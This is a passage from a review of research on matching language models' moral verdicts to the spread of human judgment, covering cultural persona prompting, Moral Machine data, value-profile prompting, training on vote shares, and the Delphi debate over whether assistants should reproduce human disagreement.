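Researchers can also state in the prompt whose judgment they want. Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, tested seven open models on MultiTP dilemmas for 20 countries, using each country's language. For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, the average distance from the national preferences was 0.454. Adding a paragraph about the country's values to the prompt reduced it only to 0.452.

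Asking the model to answer as several people with different backgrounds worked better, reducing the distance to 0.364. Dao-Sy and colleagues' own method, which combines four personas based on survey data from each country, reduced it to 0.346.

Most of that improvement may have little to do with the country. In another test, Dao-Sy and colleagues replaced the correct country's personas with those of the country least like it. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, this increased the distance by at most 0.003, while the method's total improvement was 0.07 to 0.09, depending on the baseline. For a 14-billion-parameter version, the distance increased by about 0.02. They acknowledge that less extreme choices score better on their measure, and that combining several personas tends to produce such choices for any country.

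Nationality also had an uneven effect in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, which gave models personas such as American or Japanese. The distance between GPT-4o's AMCEs and those of human players was 0.84 for Western personas compared with Western players, and 0.72 for Eastern personas compared with Eastern players. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern. The closer Eastern match is surprising if the models' defaults are Western, but Eastern players' preferences are weaker on several attributes, so a persona could bring a model closer to those players merely by weakening its preferences.

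*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found similar results outside trolley dilemmas. It tested 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models' moral judgments differed considerably between languages, but they generally matched human judgments best in English, even when the human judgments came from speakers of the other languages. The values in the models' reasoning overlapped little with those of the communities that speak each language.

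When a model reasons before answering, its verdict could depend on the language of the question or the language of its reasoning. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) points out that most multilingual tests change both together, so either could explain a different verdict in Hindi. Having the model read the dilemma in Hindi but reason in English, and the reverse, would separate the two effects.

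Newer models still change their verdicts with language, but there is little sign that these changes match the differences in human judgment. The evidence is mainly about open models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models of 2026 may differ. The estimates that Eriksson and colleagues collected show that models have some information about national differences, but their verdicts may not reflect it when someone writes in a country's language.

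A lower average distance doesn't show that the model captures differences between countries either, because the average can fall without any change in how the model treats one country relative to another. A more direct test would check, for each attribute separately, whether the model's preference varies across countries in the same direction as the players'.

### From a language to a country

Suppose two countries have the same language and equally many speakers.

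| | Country A | Country B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People spare the young | 85% | 65% | 75% |
| People spare higher status | 60% | 80% | 70% |

A model that spares the young in 75 percent of scenarios and people of higher status in 70 percent has a misalignment of zero for the language, because the two countries' differences cancel out in the target. Yet its distance from each country is √(0.10² + 0.10²), or 0.14. People in the two countries send the model identical prompts, so it cannot tailor its answers to each country, and no other answers would bring it closer to both. Its average distance from the two is always at least half the distance between them.

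If country A had three times as many speakers, the target would be 80 and 65 percent. A model that matched this target would be 0.07 from country A and 0.21 from country B, so most of the error would be in matching the smaller country.

Languages do not match countries one to one. The mapping by Jin and colleagues assigns English to more than 30 countries and territories, from the United States to Nigeria and Singapore. It lists English as the only language of Uganda, where most people have another first language. MultiTP's 107 languages also include Latin and Esperanto, though neither is the language of any country's players.

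The human preferences also don't depend on language in the way these tests assume. Awad and colleagues found the same three clusters among players who looked only at the pictures and never opened the written description. The game was available in only ten languages, and Georgian was not one of them, so MultiTP's Georgian results can't be compared with answers from players who read the dilemma in Georgian.

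Awad and colleagues describe their self-selected players as close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy part of the population. The players were also young. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* based its age groups on the players' age distribution, and its "older" group began at 32. A model that matched older or rural Indonesians could therefore look misaligned with Indonesia.

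Two findings suggest that the national differences are real despite this. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States in the World Values Survey, the more its players' preferences differed from those of American players, with a correlation of 0.49. Players in countries with greater economic inequality also more strongly preferred to spare people of higher status.

But estimates for the smallest countries are imprecise. Each session of 13 dilemmas included two about age, so 101 players who each completed one session would make about 200 choices about age. The standard error of the AMCE would then be about 0.06, which is large when national effects range only from about 0.4 to 0.6.

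National averages also leave out most of the disagreement. Suppose half of all players came from a country where players spare the young 70 percent of the time, and half from one where they do so 80 percent of the time. The difference between the countries would account for only about 1 percent of the variance in choices. The rest would be variation within each country, where 20 or 30 percent of choices spare the old. Demographic differences explain little of this variation. Among the 492,921 players who completed a survey, differences in age, gender, education, income, politics and religion each changed the nine effects by less than 0.1.

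## Methods for bringing model verdicts closer to human ones

To match human votes, a method has to make a model's verdicts more varied only on dilemmas that divide people. Some methods only change the prompt and need almost no human data, while others train a model on thousands of votes.

### Personas and councils

One inexpensive method is to have the model answer as a different person each time. The Reddit study based its personas on either commenters' stated age and gender or estimates of their age, gender and political leaning. For the estimates, Russo and colleagues used existing scores that placed each Reddit forum between −1 and +1 on these three dimensions. They averaged the scores of the forums where a user had commented, weighted by the user's number of comments in each. The prompt listed and explained the user's three scores.

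Neither kind of persona helped. The mean gaps were 0.29 and 0.27 at temperature 1, and 0.34 and 0.33 at temperature 0, where nearly all the variation in answers must come from the personas. GPT-4o-mini with one fixed prompt also had a gap of 0.34 at temperature 0, so the personas either rarely changed the verdict or changed it on the wrong dilemmas. This is unsurprising if moral disagreement has little to do with demographics, as the survey of Moral Machine players suggests.

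A council of models needs no human data. The council in the Reddit study had a slightly smaller gap than any single model (0.22, compared with 0.23 for o1). At temperature 0, the council and o1 both had a gap of 0.29. In this study, a council was therefore mainly a way to avoid relying on a poor model.

Councils also add little variety if their members lean the same way. The ten models that Taubenfeld and colleagues combined would have a gap of at least 0.33 on evenly split advice scenarios, compared with at least 0.41 for a typical single model.

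### Examples in the prompt

Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples before the question. Ni and colleagues tested it on hate speech, emotions and chatbot helpfulness, using models that output the proportion of people who would choose a label. Each prompt had five examples: two that people agreed fit the label, two that they agreed did not, and one they disagreed on.

The table shows how often the examples reduced the gap. Each figure is based on 15 comparisons across five model sizes and three styles of reasoning.

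| | Randomly chosen items | High-disagreement items |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 80% | 53% |
| Positive emotions | 60% | 67% |
| Negative emotions | 53% | 53% |
| Ambiguous emotions | 13% | 13% |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0% | 0% |

Examples made the predictions worse in every comparison on chatbot helpfulness. Four of the five examples showed agreement, so they may have led models to predict agreement elsewhere. That would make predictions better on datasets where people mostly agree and worse on others, but it would not explain why examples improved predictions on divisive posts about positive emotions. Ni and colleagues could not explain the pattern either. Anyone using examples for moral dilemmas would therefore have to test them on dilemmas with known votes.

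### Dynamic Moral Profiling

Russo and colleagues developed a prompting method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, that uses the values people mention when they explain their verdicts. It has four steps:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values in their taxonomy appears in the human comments. These frequencies form the overall distribution, G₀.
2. For each topic, obtain a distribution of values from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters αG₀. The number α controls how closely the topic follows the overall frequencies, and the researchers set it to 10.
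3. For each answer the model will give, sample a value profile from the topic's distribution. A profile might contain three values, with weights that add up to 1.
4. Give the model the profile and the dilemma, and tell it to base its verdict entirely on the profile.

On the tuition dilemma, one invented profile might give most weight to family, compassion and loyalty, and another to autonomy, parental responsibility and stability. The first would probably lead the model to condemn the refusal to pay, and the second to accept it. Both would probably lead it to condemn stealing candy from a toddler. In principle, then, varying the values divides the model's verdicts only where the values conflict, and the profiles do this without including any data on how people voted.

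The table gives the reported mean gaps in percentage points.

| | Council of models | Dynamic Moral Profiling |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,618 dilemmas | 22 | 8 |
| Low-consensus dilemmas | 31 | 5 |
| 300 unseen dilemmas | 24 | 11 |

The models' explanations also became more varied. The share of mentions that went to the models' ten most-used values fell from 81.6 to 51.3 percent, and the average entropy per dilemma rose from 0.46 to 0.52, compared with 0.57 for people. Some of this increase is expected because the prompt supplies the values and asks for a rationale based on them.

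The researchers also tried profiles built from six broad moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, instead of the 60 values. These did no better than the existing baselines, and the researchers conclude that specific values guide a model better than broad categories. It would also be useful to test profiles of random values, chosen without regard to how often people mention them. If these worked as well as the 60-value profiles, the benefit would come from varying the prompt and not from the human comments. Dao-Sy and colleagues similarly found that national personas worked almost as well when they came from the wrong country.

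### Checking the reported gaps

The 5-point gap on low-consensus dilemmas is smaller than sampling noise alone should produce. Each dilemma has about 32 human votes and as many model answers, so even a model with exactly the right underlying share would show some gap. The table compares the reported result with several benchmarks, assuming that the answers are independent and that the low-consensus group covers consensus levels from 0.5 to 0.6.

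| | Expected gap, in points |
|---|---|
| A fixed share of exactly 50% | 5 |
| 32 answers sampled from the recorded vote share | 7 |
| 32 tosses of a fair coin | 8 |
| 32 answers sampled from the population's true share | 10 |
| Dynamic Moral Profiling, as reported | 5 |

If the average number of votes were 42, the number given elsewhere in the paper, the second figure would still be about 6. Differences in the number of votes between dilemmas would raise the average, because small samples add more noise than large ones remove.

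The overall gap of 8 points is also surprisingly small. On dilemmas spread evenly over the consensus levels, even a model that predicted every true share exactly would have a gap of about 8 points. The profiles contain only information about values, so the model would have had to estimate the degree of disagreement almost perfectly from each story.

The appendix does not explain these figures, but it describes a test in which the researchers repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. If they pooled the answers from all ten runs before comparing them with the votes, the model's sampling noise on divided dilemmas would fall from about 7 points to 2, and a share close to 50 percent could then score just above 5. However, the appendix seems to describe averaging the gaps, which would not reduce the noise. Another possible explanation is that the answers were not independent, for instance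 because the profiles were balanced across the runs for each dilemma. The arithmetic does not show that the method fails, but readers cannot interpret the gap without knowing how the researchers calculated it.

The same test varied α, with these average gaps:

- α = 1: 18.2 points
- α = 5: 13.7 points
- α = 10: 8.0 points
- α = 20: 11.6 points
- α = 50: 14.2 points

The published 8 points are thus the best result from five settings of α, apparently chosen on the same dilemmas used to report it. All five beat the council's 22, so the choice of α can't account for the whole improvement. The 11 points on unseen dilemmas are a fairer estimate of how well the method works, and they are large enough to be compatible with sampling noise. But those dilemmas came from the same forum, so the result doesn't show whether the method works for other populations.

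It is also unclear why α matters so much. The usual way of fitting such a distribution adds α imaginary mentions to the real ones. For a topic with 1,000 real mentions of values, an α of 10 would supply 1 percent of the total and an α of 50 about 5 percent, so the two should produce nearly the same profiles. The large effect suggests that each topic's distribution may instead have been a random draw around the overall frequencies. With α at 10, autonomy, which makes up 5.5 percent of mentions overall, would then vary between topics by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

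### Training on votes

Researchers with enough votes can train a model to predict how people divide. Lourie and colleagues compared four ways of doing this on Scruples:

- **Majority labels** keep only the most common verdict on each item.
- **Soft labels** use the vote shares, so a story with eight votes counts as much as one with thousands.
- **Counts** treat every vote as a separate example, so popular stories count for more.
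- **The Dirichlet-multinomial loss** also uses the counts, but trains the model to predict a range of possible vote shares instead of a single share.

The last method addresses an ambiguity in ordinary predictions. A predicted share of 0.5 could represent an even split in human judgment, or near-unanimity with uncertainty about which side people would take. These situations call for different responses because more information about the case could resolve the uncertainty but not the split.

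To separate them, the model outputs a positive number αₖ for each verdict k. The predicted share is αₖ divided by A, the sum of these numbers. The size of A shows how sure the model is about that share. If yₖ people out of N gave verdict k, the loss is

−ln [ Γ(A)/Γ(A + N) × Πₖ Γ(αₖ + yₖ)/Γ(αₖ) ],

plus a term that does not depend on the prediction. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole.

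The expression in brackets is easier to understand one vote at a time. The first vote is for verdict k with probability αₖ/A. After each vote, the calculation adds 1 to A and to the α of the chosen verdict, then uses the new values for the next vote. The first vote strongly affects the prediction for the second if the α values start small, but hardly affects it if they start large.

The table shows what three predictions imply for five votes. All three give a predicted share of 0.5.

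| α for each verdict | Meaning | Chance of a unanimous vote | Chance of a 3–2 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | People are almost evenly divided | 7% | 61% |
| 1 and 1 | Any share is equally likely | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | People mostly agree, but on an unknown side | 83% | 7% |

An ordinary cross-entropy loss would treat these predictions as identical. The Dirichlet-multinomial loss penalizes the first more heavily if the vote is 5–0 and the third more heavily if it is 3–2.

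Using all the votes improved the predictions only slightly. These are the cross-entropy scores on the development set for RoBERTa, the better of the two language models. Lower is better, and the last row shows the estimated best possible score.

| | Anecdotes | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 1.043 | 0.578 |
| Soft labels | 1.027 | 0.570 |
| Counts | 1.045 | 0.570 |
| Dirichlet-multinomial | 1.027 | 0.570 |
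| BEST | 0.735 | 0.495 |

Replacing majority labels with soft labels closed about 5 percent of the gap to the best possible score on the Anecdotes and 10 percent on the Dilemmas, so most of the remaining error must have other causes. The Dirichlet-multinomial loss did no better than soft labels on cross-entropy, but that metric uses only the predicted share and does not measure whether a model's uncertainty estimates identify its unreliable predictions.

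Soft labels are the simpler choice when only the share of votes matters. The Dirichlet-multinomial loss is more useful if a system has to show users or researchers when its prediction of that share is uncertain.

### Small trained models against large prompted ones

RoBERTa is old, but small models of its type can still compete with much larger ones. Ni and colleagues trained two, ModernBERT and DeBERTa-V3, on thousands of items to predict the share of people who chose a label. They compared these with prompted language models of 8 to 671 billion parameters. The table shows DeBERTa's results on randomly chosen items next to the best result from any prompted model.

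| | Gap, trained | Gap, best prompted | Variance correlation, trained | Variance correlation, best prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.115 | 0.135 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Positive emotions | 0.178 | 0.201 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Negative emotions | 0.168 | 0.214 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Ambiguous emotions | 0.186 | 0.230 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.272 | 0.230 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

DeBERTa did better on both measures on four of the five datasets, even though the comparison favours the prompted models. Their scores come from the best of many settings, so they benefit from chance.

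The trained models, however, learned almost nothing about which items divide people on chatbot helpfulness. But ModernBERT's gap on the high-disagreement items in that dataset was 0.094, about half the best prompted model's 0.180. Its variance correlation was 0.003, so it can't have done this by recognizing divisive items. It probably predicted shares near the middle for most items, which produces a small gap on any set where every item is divisive.

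These datasets don't include moral dilemmas, but *Who Gets the Kidney?* offers some evidence from a moral task with large language models. The researchers used low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small number of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training on a small set of human decisions often made the models choose more like people and express indecision more frequently, but their level of indecision still did not match people's.

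Kohli's experiment suggests that such training may need only a few votes per item. But it needs many items, and a model trained on one community's votes learns how opinion divides in that community.

Another approach is to train models toward a reward. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026) trained two small models on moral reasoning and compared reward-maximizing methods with methods designed to preserve a range of good answers. The reward-maximizing methods worked as well or better, because high-scoring answers to the moral questions resembled one another even more than high-scoring answers in mathematics did. But the reward did not measure agreement with human vote shares, so the result does not show that a model can match a divided public without learning varied verdicts.

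### Reasoning before answering

Ni and colleagues also tested whether reasoning helps a model predict disagreement. They compared models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers people prefer, with DeepSeek-R1 models. The R1 models were trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), on tasks with checkable answers. The RLHF models answered either directly or after a prompt to reason step by step, known as chain-of-thought prompting.

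On high-disagreement items, the RLVR models had a smaller gap than their RLHF counterparts in 18 percent of 50 comparisons. Chain-of-thought reasoning reduced the RLHF models' gap in 70 percent of comparisons. The table shows the published gaps on these items, averaged over the five datasets and all model sizes.

| | Without examples | With five examples |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, direct answer | 0.26 | 0.24 |
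| RLHF, chain of thought | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| RLVR (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Without examples, the R1 models did slightly better on average than RLHF models that answered directly, but clearly worse than RLHF models that reasoned first. The 18 percent figure therefore probably compares each R1 model with the better of the two RLHF results. With examples, the benefit of chain-of-thought reasoning nearly disappeared.

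On randomly chosen items, however, the R1 models had the smaller gap in 62 percent of comparisons. Making them reason longer, by inserting the word "Wait" in place of the marker that ends their reasoning, reduced the gap further on random items but made no statistically significant difference on the divisive ones.

To find out why R1 did worse on divisive items, Ni and colleagues read its reasoning on 40 items where it disagreed with DeepSeek-V3, an RLHF model. In 85 percent of them, R1's reasoning focused on the labelling instructions and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while V3's covered how people with different backgrounds might react. They suggest that training on mathematics and code biases a model towards a single correct answer. This explanation is plausible, but the two kinds of model also differ in ways other than the rewards used to train them.

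DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025, and these tests asked models to predict other people's labels, not to give their own moral verdicts. Two studies from 2026 tested newer models on moral questions with reasoning switched on and off.

In their kidney study, Hosseini and colleagues found that reasoning brought models' ratings of responsibility closer to people's. Five of the seven models they tested both with and without reasoning held the patient with the harmful habit more responsible when they reasoned, especially for the disease and for not getting a kidney. The ratings of Claude Haiku and DeepSeek Flash rose by an average of more than 0.7 points on a five-point scale.

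Reasoning did not bring the models' allocation decisions closer to people's. Most people gave the kidney to the patient without the habit, but models with reasoning did so in only 9.4 percent of trials and models without it in 24.7 percent. This comparison overstates the effect of reasoning because Llama 4 Scout, which almost always chose that patient, has no reasoning mode and so counts only in the second group. The models tested both ways overwhelmingly preferred a random choice with or without reasoning. In most cases, their written reasoning described the patient with the habit as responsible but gave fairness as grounds for disregarding this.

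Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model judged each scenario three times with reasoning and three times without. Turning reasoning on changed the majority verdict in 1 percent of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6 percent for GPT-5.5, 8 percent for DeepSeek and 9 percent for Qwen. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because a model's three verdicts under the same setting also differed in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios.

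That low figure also suggests that reasoning did not make the verdicts much more varied. But three of the models ran at temperature 0, which suppresses variation with or without reasoning.

On the 21 scenarios where the models disagreed without reasoning, reasoning increased the average number of agreeing pairs from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Madur notes that this result is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. A simpler explanation is that scenarios picked because models disagreed once will tend to show less disagreement the next time, even if reasoning has no effect. Agreement over all 100 scenarios hardly changed, with an alpha of 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it.

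The study includes no human votes, so even a real increase in agreement between models could have moved them away from people. If the public is divided on those 21 scenarios, models that agree more with each other would match it less well.

Takemoto's results on the Moral Machine were more favourable to reasoning, but they concern average preferences, not how a model's verdicts split on each scenario. No test on moral dilemmas has yet compared current models' verdict distributions with human vote shares, item by item, with reasoning on and off.

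### Larger models

Larger size seems to help models more with finding the majority's verdict than with predicting disagreement. Ni and colleagues measured the effect of size in 30 settings. Larger models were better at finding the majority label in 87 percent of them. They had a smaller gap on random items in 70 percent, but on high-disagreement items in only 57 percent. In all six settings for negative emotions, larger models were worse at identifying which posts divided people.

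*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* also found that models were better at ranking cases than at predicting shares. Models predicted what people would do in dilemmas about whether to report someone. Their predictions ranked the cases almost as people's decisions did, with a rank correlation above 0.90, but were off by an average of 23 percentage points. The study also compared versions of OLMo, an open model, trained either to follow instructions or to reason, and found that the effect of this training on the predictions depended on the model's size.

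Models' own verdicts in STAR follow the same pattern. Larger models were better at siding with clear majorities, but they were still far too one-sided when people were divided. More varied verdicts do not necessarily reflect better judgment, though. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* found that some models were about as undecided as people, but it attributes this to randomness in their answers, not to recognition that a dilemma was hard.

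## Whether models should reproduce human disagreement

Matching the spread of human moral judgment more closely improves a model only if the model should reproduce human disagreement. A model that simulates a population clearly should, but it is much less clear that a model advising one person should.

### Predicting and simulating people

Suppose a housing charity wants to know how often landlords would turn away a tenant with a criminal record, and puts the case to 1,000 simulated landlords. If 35 percent of real landlords would refuse, a model that always gave the majority's answer would predict no refusals. The simulation has to include refusals, even though the charity considers them wrong, because its purpose is to count them. Taubenfeld and colleagues name social simulation and synthetic data as applications where a model must capture the full diversity of human behaviour.

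The model can also help the charity without giving varied verdicts, by stating that 35 percent of landlords would refuse. This is not an endorsement of the refusals, and the charity can check the figure against a survey.

### Flagging contested cases

Lourie and colleagues want models to predict what people will decide in clear cases and which cases will divide them. A system that screens complaints could then settle the clear ones and send the rest to a human reviewer. A model trained only on majority labels can't do this, because the labels don't show how close the votes were.

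Suppose 200 of 1,000 complaints would divide people, and a model flags 150 of these for review along with 80 clear ones. Reviewers then read 230 complaints, about a third of them unnecessarily, and never see 50 divisive ones. An overconfident model would miss more divisive complaints, while one that predicts disagreement where people agree would waste more of the reviewers' time.

Flagging does not require an exact match with the vote shares. If a model understated disagreement by the same proportion on every complaint, it would still rank the complaints correctly, and the reviewers could lower the threshold. But broad agreement does not make a case safe to automate, because when nearly everyone shares a prejudice, the vote is one-sided and the system does not flag the case.

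### The case for matching in advice

The main argument for varied advice, as Taubenfeld and colleagues put it, is that a model that advises millions of people and always takes the same side of an open question nudges them all in the same direction. If a million people brought the tuition dilemma to the model that accepts the refusal in 98 percent of runs, only 20,000 would hear that refusing to pay was wrong, compared with 450,000 if each asked a randomly chosen voter instead.

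Majority labels can also leave out a minority's views completely. If 40 percent of a community puts family duty first and loses every vote 60–40, a model trained on the majority labels would be trained on none of that group's verdicts.

Russo and colleagues are most concerned about dilemmas that divide people, because people are most likely to seek guidance on these. They consider exposure to several perspectives essential for thoughtful decisions. However, this is a better argument for explaining several views than for varying the verdict. Someone who asks once gets only one verdict, even from a model that perfectly matches the spread of human judgment, and only a researcher who compares many users' replies would see the variety.

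Taubenfeld and colleagues treat their comparison as a diagnostic, not a target, and do not argue that an assistant should draw its advice from the population's distribution. In their ethics statement, they go somewhat further and advocate distributional alignment as a way to represent diverse populations fairly.

They also acknowledge that users value consistent answers. That could justify one model always taking the same side, but models from different companies don't have to agree with each other, though they often do. If half of all assistants always accepted the refusal and the other half always condemned it, each user would get a consistent answer and the public would hear both views. But no single company could arrange this, and it would work only if both kinds of assistant had many users.

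### The case against advice by lottery

A model that matched the tuition votes might tell one woman that she may refuse to pay and tell another in an identical situation that refusing is wrong. Users could also repeat the question until they liked the answer. If each answer had a 55 percent chance of approving the refusal, someone who asked three times would have a 91 percent chance of getting at least one approval.

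A lottery can be a fair way to allocate a kidney that only one patient can have, and many people in the kidney experiments wanted to choose between patients at random. This reason for choosing at random doesn't apply to advice, because two people who ask for it can both get the better answer.

A model that matches the spread of human votes also reproduces their flaws, including careless clicks and prejudice. If 10 percent of people hold a prejudiced view, a model that always sides with the majority never expresses it, but a matched model would express it in about 10 percent of its replies. If 60 percent hold the view, the matched model does better, expressing it in about 60 percent of replies instead of all of them. Neither result is acceptable, so an assistant needs some standard besides the votes.

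### The Delphi dispute

Researchers had a similar argument about Delphi, a model described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments, some of them from Scruples. Users type in a situation and Delphi returns a verdict. For example, it says killing a bear is wrong, but killing a bear to save a child is okay. The public demo received more than four million queries.

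Delphi gives a single verdict rather than a vote share. But the dispute over it concerned the assumption that a model can take its moral verdicts from what people happen to think, and matching vote shares relies on the same assumption.

Talat, Blix and colleagues argued in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that it is a category error to treat the average moral judgment as the correct one. They compared Delphi's method with a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and their average was very close to the true weight. An ox has a single weight that anyone can check on a scale, but they argued that moral questions have no answer of that kind. In parts of Europe, for instance, most people hold anti-Roma views, and Talat and colleagues consider the resulting discrimination unethical whatever the majority thinks. They later published the critique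 under a new title, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022).

In a later version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues replied that their approach does not depend on whether moral truths exist, and they take no side on that question. People who believe in moral truths could see many judgments as converging on those truths, as many guesses converge on the number of marbles in a jar, while people who don't could see the judgments as the raw material from which humans construct morality.

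The marble analogy is a poor defence of matching. If the crowd's judgments are guesses at a truth, their spread is error, and an adviser should report the best estimate instead of a random guess from the crowd. Suppose 101 people each have an independent 55 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The majority will be right about 84 percent of the time, but a randomly chosen person will be right only 55 percent of the time. Averaging doesn't help with prejudice, however, because it removes only errors that point in different directions.

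Talat and colleagues also objected that a model can't give moral verdicts and remain purely descriptive, because a verdict tells people how to act. Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported moral opinions from many countries since 1981 without endorsing them. They said they did not endorse using Delphi for people's decisions and acknowledged the risk that people would treat it as a moral authority.

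A survey reports what share of a population holds a view, whereas Delphi answers "it's wrong" without naming a population or a share. A model that stated the estimated vote share would be much more like a survey. A model that varied its verdicts would not, because each user would still receive only a verdict.

Even an accurate statistic can influence opinion. Jiang and colleagues note that people are more likely to say an action should be avoided if they believe most others try to avoid it. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people who learned they were in the minority often became less confident or changed their verdict.

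Another objection was that conflicting judgments are useful for describing a society but can't form a coherent ethical system. Jiang and colleagues answered that only the final principles have to be consistent, not people's initial judgments. They drew on the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed sometimes revising a theory to fit common moral judgments and sometimes rejecting popular judgments that conflict with justice. This is a reasonable defence of collecting divided votes, but it does not justify repeating them as advice, because a model that reproduces the division has done none of this revision.

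Jiang and colleagues applied one standard that did not come from the votes. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities and checked whether Delphi agreed that each group had each right. It failed to agree in 1.3 percent of cases overall, and in 6.1 percent of those about socio-economic status, such as being poor or homeless. Some failures may reflect real inequality, because the overall rate fell to 0.2 percent when the statements said that people *should* have the right. Additional training data, much of it about identity, reduced the original failure rate from 1.3 to 0.7 percent.

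Jiang and colleagues accept that such a standard excludes some opinions, including support for slavery, and argue that no model can represent every viewpoint at once. Someone must then decide which opinions to exclude, and they can't determine that from the votes.

Talat and colleagues were also concerned about accountability. They said that moral views change through argument, and that views most people once accepted, such as that slavery was justified, can later seem absurd. People can challenge a person who makes a judgment, but a model's verdict combines the judgments of many workers who neither control it nor know about it. They called this "populism without democracy". Keeping minority views in the distribution addresses part of the problem, since opponents of slavery were once a minority. But a randomly drawn minority verdict can't answer objections or persuade anyone the way an opponent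 in a debate can.

*Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023) audits Delphi's answers on US political issues. It repeats several of these concerns about Delphi as an adviser but calls the model a useful sandbox for studying how to align language models with a diverse population.

### One answer that sets out the range of views

An assistant can explain the main views in one reply instead of picking one at random or always giving the same one. Russo and colleagues tested a version of this that merges several of their value profiles into a single explanation. They showed 100 paid participants five dilemmas each, with a baseline explanation and a merged one in random order. Participants chose the explanation they preferred and rated both from 1 to 7.

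| | Baseline | Merged explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| Reflects multiple reasonable perspectives | 4.11 | 4.46 |
| Helpful for making a moral judgment | 4.92 | 5.02 |
| Easy to understand | 5.18 | 5.24 |
| Respectful | 5.31 | 5.34 |
| Consistent with basic ethical standards | 5.44 | 5.47 |

The 51.6 percent preference amounts to 258 choices against 242 in 500 comparisons, so the baseline would have won if nine of those choices had gone the other way. Russo and colleagues report a p-value of 0.032, which would mean that chance alone rarely produces so large a difference. But a simple binomial test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.5, and the 95 percent interval for the preference runs from 47 to 56 percent, so the study is compatible with no preference. A preference of this size would need about 4,500 comparisons to reach the reported p-value.

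The higher rating for multiple perspectives is better supported, with a p-value below 0.001. But the merged explanations averaged 4.46 on a scale where 4 is neutral, so many participants probably did not find them especially balanced. None of the other four ratings differed significantly, and the added perspectives did not make the explanations noticeably harder to understand.

The participants were also judging other people's dilemmas. Someone who must soon decide what to do about their own may care more about getting a clear recommendation, or may be more grateful for an objection they had overlooked. Testing this would require participants with their own dilemmas and, ideally, following up to learn what they decided and whether they regretted it.

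An assistant that sets out several views still needs to know how people divide. If it set out several views on every question, it would present stealing candy from a toddler as a matter of debate. An estimate of the share of people who hold each view can help it decide when to include a second view and whether to describe that view as common or rare. It could still consistently recommend one course of action and add that many people would disagree, and why.

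### Whose disagreement

All these uses require choosing a population, and the choice can reverse the majority verdict. Suppose a landlord turns away a family because they are Roma, in a country where 4 percent of residents are Roma. Suppose also that 5 percent of the Roma residents, 60 percent of the other residents, and 20 percent of the users of an international forum find the refusal acceptable.

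| Population | Find the refusal acceptable | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Forum users | 20% | Wrong |
| The whole country | 58% | Acceptable |
| Roma residents | 5% | Wrong |

A model that matched the country perfectly would have a gap of 0.53 from the people the landlord's decision affects. Including them in the national sample hardly narrows the gap, because they are so few. Each Roma vote would have to count more than five times as much as any other to produce a tie.

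Giving priority to those affected seems right in this case, but it is not a general solution. In the tuition dilemma, the people affected include the brother, who wants the money, and the children, who might lose it. They know the most about the situation, but they also have the most to gain from a particular verdict. Uninvolved voters are more impartial but may not understand what those affected could lose.

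Which population a model should match also depends on its use. A simulation of the country's landlords should match their judgments, including their prejudices, but a company that advises tenants has no reason to adopt the same distribution of judgments.

Existing datasets mostly represent people who were easy to reach. Russo and colleagues note that AITA has more than 22 million members but overrepresents people who are online and comfortable disclosing personal experiences in public. They expect its verdicts to reflect Western, Anglo-American norms because the forum is in English. Lourie and colleagues urge developers to consider their own users' norms before deploying a model, since one community's norms may not suit another.

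A general-purpose chatbot often does not know which community a user belongs to. Taubenfeld and colleagues suggest that in such cases it should rely on human consensus and express appropriate uncertainty. It is still unclear whose consensus this should be, since most of their raters came from two countries.

Naming the place in the question helps only if the model has learned the local norms. Delphi, whose training data mainly reflect the United States, labeled greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam. Jiang and colleagues count these answers as a sign of cultural awareness. But Delphi also labeled the greeting "okay" in Qatar and eating with the left hand "normal" in India, and they count both answers as mistakes.
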